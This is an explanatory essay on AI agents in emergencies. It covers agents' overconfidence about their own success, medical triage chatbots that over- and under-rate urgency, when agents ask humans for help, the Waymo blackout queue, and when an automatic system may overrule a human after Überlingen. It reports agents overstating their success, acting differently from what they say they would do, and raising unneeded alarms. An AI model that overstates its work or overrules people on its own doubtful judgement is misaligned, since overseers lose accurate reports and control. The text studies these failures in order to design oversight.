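Staying put would have been right for the Cruise taxi, but it would be wrong on a railway crossing or in front of a fire station. Waymo's driverless cars blocked streets when they stopped during a blackout in San Francisco. Designers can list the conditions under which each fallback is safe and have the monitor check them. But the monitor must then detect a railway crossing or a person under the car, which may be as hard as the judgements the fallback was supposed to avoid.

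Stopping may also be only the first part of a safe response. The reactor at Three Mile Island shut itself down automatically within seconds of the first fault, but its fuel kept producing heat and needed cooling water. In the cooling example, the figure of 1 for stopping is correct only if the plant is safe once it stops. If the plant must keep pumping water after it stops and its pumps run on electricity it generates itself, the fallback must include another source of power.

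## How far the confidence of AI systems can be trusted in new situations

The Cruise taxi's software needed a sign that its classification of the crash might be wrong. The simplest such sign is the confidence that an AI system states, and several of the methods above depend on it. Researchers have tested this confidence in many systems and found it unreliable when agents predict the success of their own work, but much better when AI systems predict events in the outside world.

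### Calibration and discrimination

Stated probabilities can be wrong in two ways. They may not match how often the predicted outcomes occur, which is poor calibration. They may also be no higher for successes than for failures, which is poor discrimination.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the predictions into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and find the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the actual frequency. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions:

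ECE = Σ (predictions in bin/all predictions) × |average stated probability − actual frequency|

For example, suppose an agent attempts 100 repairs. It states a 90% chance of success for 60 of them, and 42 of those succeed (70%). It states a 50% chance for the other 40, and 20 succeed (50%). Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing scores 0.5 on average. If an agent gives 90% and 60% to two repairs that succeed, and 70% and 30% to two that fail, the success has the higher probability in three of the four success-failure pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

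A system can do well on one measure and badly on the other. The calibrated but useless program described earlier, which gives every warning a 2% chance, has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. Another agent might give a 99% chance of success to 50 repairs that succeed and a 98% chance to 50 that fail. Its AUROC is 1, but its ECE is 0.485 if the bins are ten points wide. Recalibration can fix this agent by turning its 98% into a low number, but it can't help the program distinguish between warnings that all have the same probability.

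Researchers knew before today's language models that neural networks could be badly calibrated, especially on unfamiliar data. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that large image classifiers were more accurate than older, smaller ones but also more overconfident, and that a simple recalibration fixed most of this on familiar data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that a common type of network assigns almost total confidence to its answer when an input is far enough from the training data, in nearly any direction. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) tested many methods of estimating uncertainty on data that was altered to be less and less like the training data. Calibration got worse as the difference grew, and good calibration on ordinary test data often didn't carry over to the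 altered data.

### Agents that predict their own success

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested whether coding agents know when they will succeed. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of changes to real software that need 107 lines of code on average. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks. A second agent built on the same model then estimated the chance of success. It could read files but not run the tests, and it made its estimate at one of several points:

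- before the work, from the task and the existing software
- during the work, after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps
- after the work, from the finished change
- after the work, with an instruction to look for bugs first

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after | 73% | 77% | 61% |
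| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All the averages in the table are far too high, and the estimates distinguished successful tasks from failed ones little better than chance. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful tasks were below 30%.

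Seeing the finished work didn't help the models tell successes from failures. AUROC was lower after the work than before it for all three models, although the differences were small enough to be due to chance. In one task involving a web browser's dark mode, the agent first estimated a 45% chance of success because it might not find the exact name of a setting. After seeing a plausible solution, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the solution failed.

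The models' estimates of their chance of success usually fell as they worked. The average dropped from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude. Such a drop would be a poor signal to call for help, because confidence fell on successful and failed tasks alike, and the averages for the two groups stayed within five points of each other. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on the tasks it solved. Gemini was a partial exception, because its estimates became better at separating successes from failures, with AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64 by the halfway point.

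Looking for bugs reduced the overconfidence. The share of failed tasks given at least a 70% chance of success fell from 72% to 45%. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line change an 85% chance of success. A reviewer looking for bugs noticed that a later step would discard the new data and gave it 25%, and the change failed. But looking for bugs took nearly twice as many steps, and an agent in an emergency may not have time for that.

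For GPT, the instruction to search for bugs lowered estimates by 11 points on successes and 12 on failures, so it added no useful information. Simple recalibration worked better. Platt scaling reduced GPT's ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, while the bug search reduced it to 0.30. But recalibration left the AUROC at 0.58, so the corrected estimates were right on average but barely helped distinguish which tasks would fail. For Gemini and Claude, the bug search lowered estimates more on failures than on successes, which is a real improvement if it holds up in a larger sample.

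A second opinion from another company's model may not help either. Before work began, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When told to look for bugs, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those.

### Harder tasks and better agents

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) reports similar results for three models on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. Each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone. On the easier of two sets of tasks, the average estimate exceeded the true success rate by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, a large model, and by 22 and 38 points for two small ones, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder set, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points.

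All three models lowered their estimates for the harder set, but by less than their success rates fell. This matters for emergencies because they may be harder than anything an agent usually faces. In one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated their chance of success at 88%, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since replaced the models that Kaddour and colleagues tested, and better agents can't overestimate their average success by as much. According to Suvarna and colleagues, the best systems now complete 87.4% of the harder set, so their average estimate can be at most 12.6 points too high. But a small average gap doesn't mean that an agent can recognise the tasks it will fail. An agent that always estimates its chance of success at 100% would have a gap of only 12.6 points here, and a much larger one in a new kind of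 emergency that it usually handles badly.

### Training an agent to predict failure

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained small agents to make better predictions about themselves. The agents did simulated household chores, played text games and shopped online. At each step, the agent stated a probability c that the whole attempt would succeed. Part of its reward was:

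1 − (c − Y)²

Here Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. This turns the squared measure of inaccuracy from the pilot example into a reward, so an agent earns the most by stating the true probability.

Training agents on recorded attempts improved how well their confidence distinguished success from failure. The AUROC, for which 0.5 is chance, rose from 0.52 to 0.68 for chores, from 0.58 to 0.72 for games and from 0.46 to 0.85 for shopping. Live training on the chores reduced the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and actual success rate, from 0.42 to below 0.12 with no loss in performance. So agents' overconfidence about their own success is at least partly a result of how developers train them, and developers can reduce it.

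Some of the improvement may come from two simple clues, the step number and the length of the agent's output. A formula that used only these clues predicted success with an AUROC of about 0.8 or more in all three settings. After Hathidara removed the effect of both, the trained agents' AUROC was 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, still better than chance.

The agents mostly learned which tasks they would fail. They were much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. An agent with this training might correctly predict that it will probably fail to repair a certain pump, but not detect that a normally easy repair is going wrong. Like recalibration, the method needs many completed attempts.

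### Forecasting events in the outside world

AI systems do much better at predicting events that don't depend on their own work. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which bots and ten professional forecasters answer the same questions, such as what petrol will cost next month. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to rule out chance.

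On a yes-or-no question, if the event happens, the bots' score against the professionals is:

100 × ln(bots' probability/professionals' probability)

The bots would score −0.26 if they gave 49.9% to an event that happened and the professionals gave it 50%. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots averaged −20.03, which is like giving that event 41%. This scoring rewards both calibration and discrimination, so the bots could hardly have scored as close to the professionals as −0.26 with badly inflated probabilities.

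The result doesn't prove that bots and professionals are equally good. In the spring round, when the gap was 1.25 points, Metaculus warned that a gap too small to confirm shouldn't be treated as a tie. The data were consistent with anything from a 4.87-point lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the bots. The bots also benefit from working as a team, and an agent in an emergency may be working alone. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

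Another comparison uses superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) concludes that the best models have probably caught up with them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the models were compared with old human forecasts, all from a single exercise in 2024. That objection doesn't apply to the Metaculus tournaments, where professionals answer new questions in each round.

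Some of the forecasting bots' advantage over the coding agents may come from preparation rather than from the kind of question they answer. The bots can search the news and combine several forecasts, and their makers improve them between rounds. The coding agents received a single instruction and no feedback on earlier estimates.

### Which predictions an emergency needs

In the cooling example, the agent's main estimate is p, the probability that the failure is real. This is a prediction about the plant, so the forecasting results are more relevant to it than the coding results. An agent that overrates its own work doesn't necessarily overrate danger, and may even underrate danger if it plans to deal with the problem itself.

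Suppose the agent could try to restart the cooling pump while the plant keeps running. If the failure is real and the restart works, nothing is lost. If s is the chance that the restart works, the expected loss is 20p(1 − s). When p is 20% and d is 0.1, asking the engineer has an expected loss of 0.68, so trying the restart is better only if s is above 83%. An agent as overconfident as Gemini 3 Pro was before its coding tasks would put s at 99% when it is really 22%. Even with a perfect estimate of p, it would choose the restart, expecting to lose 0.04 when the average loss would be 3.12.

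The forecasting results are also limited as evidence about emergencies. About a third of the yes-or-no questions in the spring tournament resolved yes, whereas the agent in the plant needs to know whether p is above or below 0.6%. If 99 events each had a 0.6% chance, fewer than one would happen on average, so a tournament of that size can't show whether events a bot rates at 0.6% really happen 0.2% or 2% of the time. Tournament questions are also chosen in advance, and the bots get an hour and a half to answer each one. In an emergency, the agent may have only a few minutes and may not know which question to ask.

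### Missed emergencies and false alarms in medicine

Medical triage, which means sorting patients by how urgently they need care, is a closer comparison. The AI system sees signs of a possible danger and has to judge how quickly someone should respond. Several studies from 2026 count missed emergencies and false alarms separately, using written cases with a known correct answer:

- Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested OpenAI's consumer health service on 60 cases. They wrote 16 versions of each, changing details such as the patient's race or whether a relative had played down the symptoms.
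- Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, gave each chatbot 112 psychiatric cases at four levels of urgency.
- Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, submitted 50 cases three times each to six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. Half of the cases were emergencies.
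- *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers questions about breathing problems, put to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1.

| Study | Emergencies rated too low | Other cases rated too high |
|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | 33 of 64 (52%) | 83 of 128 non-urgent cases (65%) |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 23 of 415 (5.5%) | 763 of about 1,260 (61%) |
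| Cai and colleagues | 6 of 450 (1.3%) | 5 of 450 sent to emergency care (1.1%) |
| Breathing problems | 23 of 150 high-risk cases (15%) | 29 of 450 cases of all kinds (6%) |

The psychiatric study found a strong bias towards alarm, with all 15 chatbots overrating urgency on balance. Those that missed fewer emergencies tended to raise more false alarms. In the breathing study, the models underrated urgency more often (41 responses) than they overrated it (29). A designer therefore can't assume that an AI system will err on the side of caution.

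False alarms in these studies were often mild. Most of the psychiatric errors were off by one level, such as advising a patient to see someone within a week when routine care would do. The chatbots sent only about 16% to 19% of the non-emergency cases for immediate care. If the plant's agent had no engineer to ask, missed 5.5% of real failures and stopped for 18% of false signals, the value of its caution would depend on how common failures are. If 2% of 1,000 warnings were real, it would lose about 217, compared with 400 if it always continued. If only 0.2% were real, it would lose about 184, compared with 40 if it always continued.

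The chatbots' stated confidence was almost useless for finding their mistakes. They rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of the psychiatric cases, including all 23 missed emergencies. Yet they were fairly good at ranking cases by urgency, and differed mainly in where they set the boundaries between urgency levels. Weilnhammer and colleagues calculated a correction for each chatbot's boundaries and applied it to reworded versions of the same cases. Accuracy improved, and the chatbots caught as many emergencies as before. An agent's ranking of dangers may therefore be useful even when its stated confidence isn't, but this test didn't include any new cases.

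The urology results show how well recent models can do on well-described cases. GPT-5.6 Sol caught every emergency and sent 4% of the other cases to emergency care. Claude Opus 4.8 raised no false alarms but missed 6.7% of emergencies. Its answers also varied between attempts. For 3 of the 25 emergencies, at least one of its three answers wasn't urgent enough, and an agent that has to act at once may get only one attempt.

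Real patients are harder for AI systems to triage. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, a study of 39,375 patients at a Greek hospital, the best of seven older models gave the same urgency level as the doctors in 61.7% of cases. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review of earlier studies, found that tools underrated urgency in 2% to 17.2% of cases and overrated it in 8% to 29%.

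### How the form of the answer changes the result

ChatGPT Health's 52% rate of missed emergencies comes from only four written cases, which describe an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), each with and without test results. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the basic version of these cases to six other models. With the original instructions, which required a choice among four lettered options, the models missed 17%. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's own words and let the models answer freely, the models missed 50%. When the models had to answer the same rewritten cases with one letter, they missed 21%.

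The 50% figure understates how careful most of the free answers were. They typically told the patient to get medical help the same day, and to go straight to emergency care if, for example, a glucose reading was high. The judges had to reduce this advice to one of four urgency levels and chose the second most urgent. A doctor who checked two of these answers considered them safe.

Making a model choose a lettered answer can also worsen its results. In a separate asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 25 of its free answers but in only 4 of 25 when it had to choose a letter. The plant's agent has to choose among a few actions, so a test in which it only describes the situation could be misleading. Its designers should test it with the same choices it will have in a real emergency.

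### Emergencies that don't look typical

ChatGPT Health missed none of the emergencies in 128 further responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the main artery. The emergencies it missed were ones where the danger lay in how the patient's condition might develop. In one answer about the asthma attack, it identified a rise in carbon dioxide as an early warning but gave it less weight because the patient could still speak in full sentences. A new kind of plant failure could produce a similar mix of one worrying reading and several normal ones.

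In borderline cases, a comment from family or friends that played down the symptoms raised the share of changed recommendations from 3% to 13%, though most of the changed answers were still medically acceptable. Staff at a plant may similarly have explained away a warning before the agent sees it.

It can also be unclear what the right answer was. The case that models missed most often, asthma described only by its symptoms, counted as an emergency in the original study, but the doctor who reviewed the answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't think it was one. If doctors can't agree on how urgent a familiar illness is, engineers may find it even harder to agree on the correct response to a failure nobody has seen before. Without an agreed answer, they can't measure how well calibrated an agent's judgement of urgency is.

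## Whether asking for help works when time is short

An agent that can't judge its own work, or how urgent an unfamiliar failure is, could ask someone who can. In practice, though, agents often ask at the wrong times, and the answer can come too late. The theory of deference mostly assumes instead that the agent asks whenever asking is worthwhile and that the human answers at once.

### Whether agents ask at the right times

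DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested when eight language models escalate, meaning hand a decision to a human. Each model predicted real outcomes, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a comment toxic and which of two films someone would prefer. A fifth, separate check used dilemmas about self-driving cars. The model also received a hint about how often such predictions are right, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. It then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate.

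Their rule, described earlier, weighs the harm of an error against the harm of asking. If an error is four times as bad as asking, an agent should escalate unless it is at least 75% sure of being right. At first the researchers didn't tell the models how bad either was, to find each model's default threshold. They defined this as the accuracy at which the model escalated half the time.

| Model | Default threshold for acting alone |
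|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% |

A model with a threshold above 100% would be expected to escalate more than half the time even if it were certain to be right. Neither a model's size nor its maker predicted its threshold.

In the cooling example, suppose the engineer answers instantly, so d = 0, and the agent is 60% sure that the plant is safe. With GPT-5-mini's threshold, the agent would continue and have an expected loss of 8, although asking would have an expected loss of only 0.5. With Llama 3.3's threshold, the agent would usually ask even when it was certain, and waste the engineer's time.

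The models' overconfidence about their own accuracy didn't determine how often they escalated. Mixtral 8x7B was the most overconfident on average but still one of the most reluctant to act alone. Averages could also hide large errors. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of its own accuracy was 80%, close to the actual 78%, but its estimates were 38 points too low for one group of loans and 27 points too high for one group of comments.

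DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two models that an error is four times as bad as asking for help. This raised Qwen3.5-9B's share of correct choices between acting and asking only from 62% to 64%, and letting it reason first without being told this left the share at 62%. Doing both raised it to 79%. GPT-5-mini's share rose from 65% to 76% when it was told how bad an error is, to 73% with more reasoning, and to 87% with both. The best results for both models required reasoning, which takes time.

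Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, worked better still. After training on step-by-step calculations, Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice almost every time, even for films, which the training examples didn't cover. But without the hint, the model made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and did correct arithmetic with the wrong number. At the four-to-one cost ratio, it was then right only 48% to 68% of the time. Training can teach an agent the rule, but applying it requires an estimate of the agent's accuracy, and nobody can reliably estimate that for a new kind of emergency.

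### Saying one thing and doing another

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on 156 short scenarios about files, calendars, purchases and similar tasks. A model could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. In an emergency at a plant, an agent that needs a missing fact, such as whether a valve is closed, could get it from another sensor, but one that needs permission to stop the plant has to reach a person with the authority to give it.

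Every model asked for permission less often when doing a task than when judging someone else's proposal for it. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgements but ended only 4.2% of the actual tasks with a question. The cause is unclear because the two tests differed in several ways. For example, in the tasks the models had to devise their own action and nobody mentioned permission. But an agent running a plant is in much the same position, so designers shouldn't rely on its answers about what it would do.

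Many scenarios came in pairs meant to differ in only one feature, such as whether the agent would move a file to the bin or delete it permanently. Making an action irreversible reduced how often the models acted by 17 to 63 percentage points, and raising the stakes reduced it by 0 to 65 points. Some pairs accidentally differed in other features too. In the other pairs, higher stakes reduced how often Claude Opus 4.8 acted by 100 points, but reduced it by only 12 points for GPT-5.6 Sol.

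A system can score well overall and still rarely change its decision between the two cases in a pair. Pochampally wrote a crude rule that looked for words associated with risk or missing information. It agreed with three human judges more often than eight of the ten models did, but its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs. The judges were students who agreed with each other only moderately, so their answers are a rough guide to when an agent should ask.

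The models did much better with written rules. When a stated policy settled the answer, three of them made 97% to 100% of decisions correctly, and their few mistakes were all unnecessary questions. A plain "yes" led a model to act 97.5% of the time when it had asked a simple question about permission, but only a third of the time when it had asked about timing. An unclear question can therefore lead to a second exchange and more delay.

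### Asking only when the answer would help

Being unsure is not enough reason to ask for help. If the engineer sees the same ambiguous readings as the agent and has nothing to add, her answer won't improve the decision. A confident agent can still badly need help if it has missed something she knows.

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, base the decision whether an agent should ask for help on the probability that help would materially improve the result. They prove that the best policy is to ask whenever this probability exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold by limiting missed support, which is how often the agent acts alone when help would have made a difference. With a limit of 5%, the agent may act alone in up to 5 of every 100 such cases.

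The agent can find out whether help would have mattered only by asking for it, so the method also has it ask at random in some cases below the threshold. If it asks in one in ten of them, each case where help turns out to matter counts as ten when the method adjusts the threshold. In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash on four kinds of task, the agent asked for help much less often with this method than when the model decided on its own, with a similar or lower rate of missed support.

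This is a better target than uncertainty alone, but the method learns from repeated cases, and rare emergencies provide few of them. It also counts how often the agent asks for help but doesn't measure how long each answer takes.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis were designed to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But sometimes a car sent a request to a remote worker to confirm that it could proceed, and waited for the reply.

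Asking remote workers for help normally worked well for Waymo's self-driving cars. Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter published by his office (2026) that answers take seconds on average and that its cars resolve most requests before a worker replies. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote workers were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals during the blackout. But so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed. Waymo (2026) told California's public utilities regulator in a filing that the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual level and replies slowed. Some cars stood at intersections while they waited, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the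 service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area, and the company recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo points out that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary traffic, so it doesn't show how many cars were waiting for an answer.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a stalled Waymo car blocked its way. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The dispatchers were also short of time because the city received about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day, most of them unrelated to driverless cars.

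Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that its cars have more context, send fewer requests and drive "more decisively".

### How quickly a queue grows

The delays can become so long because requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute, and a blackout raises new requests to 60 a minute. The backlog then grows by 40 a minute. After ten minutes, 400 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait 400/20 = 20 minutes if the staff answer them in order.

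In general, if λ requests arrive each minute and the staff can answer μ, the wait after t minutes is:

(λ − μ)t/μ

Each minute of the surge adds two minutes to the wait. The queue also outlasts the surge. If requests fall to 10 a minute after the first ten minutes, staff who can handle 20 a minute reduce the backlog by only 10 a minute and need another 40 minutes to clear it. In San Francisco, the largest number of reports about driverless cars came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service.

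An agent that asks for help also delays every request behind it in the queue. At 20 answers a minute, each request takes up three seconds of the staff's capacity. An extra request at the start of the ten-minute surge makes about 600 later ones wait three seconds longer, which adds up to 30 minutes of waiting. The loss of 0.1 for the engineer's time in the cooling example doesn't include this delay, so an agent that considers only its own plant will ask too often when the queue is long.

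Average demand is a poor guide to how many staff are needed, because one emergency often affects many places at the same time. Suppose 1,000 plants each ask a question once every 1,000 minutes on average, and the staff can answer 20 questions a minute. If the plants' problems are unrelated, the staff get about one question a minute and have plenty of time. If a storm sets off a warning at every plant at once, the last plant in the queue waits 50 minutes. The emergency can also affect the people who are supposed to help. Waymo began to recall some cars at about 3 pm because its own facilities had lost power.

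### The cooling example with a longer wait

Suppose the usual chance of damage before the engineer answers, d = 0.1, is for a one-minute wait, and each further minute also carries a 10% risk. Then d = 1 − 0.9^t for a wait of t minutes.

| Wait for an answer | d | Ask when p is between | Expected loss from asking at p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.10 | 0.6% and 31% | 0.68 |
| 2 minutes | 0.19 | 0.6% and 20% | 1.02 |
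| 5 minutes | 0.41 | 0.9% and 10% | 1.86 |
| 10 minutes | 0.65 | 1.5% and 6.7% | 2.78 |
| 20 minutes | 0.88 | 4.3% and 5.1% | 3.64 |

Stopping always has an expected loss of 1, so at p = 20% asking is no longer worthwhile once the wait reaches just under two minutes. With the queue above, the wait reaches two minutes only a minute after the surge begins. After about 21 minutes, asking is not the best option at any probability.

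The agent therefore needs to know the current wait, not the usual one. An agent that assumes a one-minute wait when the wait is actually 20 minutes will ask at p = 20%, and its expected loss will be 3.64 instead of 1. Operators could prevent this error by sending every agent an up-to-date estimate of the wait, as some telephone helplines do for callers. An agent could also stop the plant first and then ask whether to restart it, so that a slow answer would lead to lost production rather than a destroyed plant.

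The taxis caused the problem by stopping to wait. Stopping to ask for confirmation makes sense at a quiet junction when the answer takes seconds, but a taxi that waits many minutes for an answer can block an ambulance.

### What critics wanted Waymo to change

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, he warned that an earthquake would have been worse, and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for backup remote staff. Both wanted extra permit requirements for large fleets.

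More staff would help, but the company in the calculation above would need three times its normal capacity to keep up with the surge, and the extra staff would be idle most of the time. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith speculates that part of the cause may be that companies are bad at sorting and assigning requests once there are too many to handle. His point about sorting applies to any long queue. In this case, some stalled cars blocked others, so freeing one car first might have released several.

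If 3 of the 60 requests each minute are urgent and the staff answer those first, the urgent requests hardly wait at all. The other requests share the remaining 17 answers a minute, so after ten minutes a new one waits about 24 minutes instead of 20. This is a large benefit for a small loss, provided that the agents can tell which requests are urgent. If every agent marks its own request as urgent, a new request again waits 20 minutes. Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that it had created a system for prioritising problems, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. It declined to say when it would have more capacity.

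Waymo's main remedy was to have its cars request confirmation less often. If two thirds of the requests in the example disappeared, the staff could only just keep up. But the company had introduced the confirmations as a precaution, and without them some of the cars' mistakes will go uncorrected. The 7,000 successful crossings are encouraging, but workers had confirmed some of them, so they don't show how well the cars would do alone.

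The remedy is also specific to blackouts, and a city's next shared emergency may be one that nobody has prepared the cars for. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service there again in November 2026, when several taxis couldn't get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams.

### Opposite instructions over Überlingen

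Even quick help can do harm if it conflicts with what another system has already started to do. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board the two planes.

Both planes carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and tells the crew to climb or descend if a collision is likely. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, describes the last minute. Thirty-six seconds before the collision, TCAS told the Boeing's crew to descend, and they began to do so within about two seconds. TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb, but an air traffic controller in Zurich had told them to descend, and they kept descending.

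The controller had noticed the danger too late. He was working alone because his Swiss employer had for years let one of its two night controllers rest when traffic was light. He also gave the Tupolev's crew the wrong position for the Boeing, according to Flight International. The Boeing's crew told Zurich about their TCAS descent 13 seconds before the collision, which left almost no time for a new instruction.

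The TCAS instructions would have moved the planes apart if both crews had followed them. The controller's instruction might also have worked if the Boeing had stayed level. But one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller, so both planes descended, with fatal results. The BFU found that the rules for responding to TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the crews had no clear order of priority.

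Later rules gave the automatic system priority. The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* (ACAS is the general name for systems like TCAS) requires pilots to follow the system's instruction at once, even if a controller has told them to do something else, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports such an instruction, the controller must not try to change the plane's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. The version from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, also warns pilots not to rely on what they see, because the aircraft in view may not be the one that caused the alert.

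Crews don't always follow these instructions. Learmount describes a near miss in which the pilot of a Boeing 767 ignored an instruction to descend and instead climbed, as the controller had asked. The other plane was climbing too, because its crew had obeyed their own system. The planes passed about 120 metres apart vertically and half a kilometre horizontally.

A rule that crews must always follow the controller over the automatic system would also have prevented contradictory orders, but the controller would have had to notice every conflict in time and instruct both crews. The case for the automatic system is therefore strongest in the last seconds, when a human has no time to work out what both planes are doing. It also depends on the system having one narrow task and on the two planes receiving compatible instructions.

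This gives limited support to letting an AI agent overrule a human. If an engineer tells the agent to keep the plant running but a well-tested protection system detects that the core is about to overheat, a similar rule would let the protection system stop the plant. The case is much weaker for a general-purpose agent relying on its own doubtful estimate in an untested situation. Designers would also have to make sure that the automatic action was safe whatever the engineer had already done.

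### When another second of thought is worth it

An agent that can't wait for a human may still be able to think for longer itself. This has the same problem as asking, because the danger can grow in the meantime. Bailo (2026), in *System Switch*, cites a principle that Russell and Wefald set out in 1991, which is to compute only when the computation is worth its cost. In terms of expected loss, the agent should keep thinking if:

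loss from the best action now − loss from the action chosen after thinking > extra loss from the delay

Suppose the plant's agent can't reach the engineer and puts the chance of a failure at 20%. Its best action is to stop, with a loss of 1. It could instead analyse the sensor data further, and would then be equally likely to put the chance at 1% or 39%. At 1% it would continue, with an expected loss of 0.2, and at 39% it would stop. If the analysis took no time, the average loss would be 0.6, which is 0.4 less than if it stopped immediately.

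Let δ be the chance that a real failure does its damage during the analysis. In 19.5% of all warnings (half of 39%), the failure is real and the analysis would lead the agent to stop in time if there were no delay. The expected loss in each of these cases rises by 19δ, so the delay adds 0.195 × 19 × δ, or about 3.7δ, to the overall expected loss. The analysis is worthwhile only if δ is below about 11%. At the same 10% risk per minute as before, the agent has about 65 seconds to finish it.

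If further analysis could only move the estimate to 10% or 30%, the agent would stop in either case, so it shouldn't spend any time on that analysis. Each second of delay also adds more to the expected loss from stopping as the danger becomes more likely, about 0.007 at p = 20% and about 0.02 at p = 60%. An agent that is already waiting for the engineer can use the time to think without adding delay.

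The agent has to predict how useful its thinking will be before doing it, which is difficult. Bailo's experiments in the computer game Doom test one way to decide whether to think. A small, fast model chose a command every half second. A larger model reasoned about the situation only when triggered, for example when the fast model was unsure or the player was stuck. The game didn't pause while the larger model was thinking.

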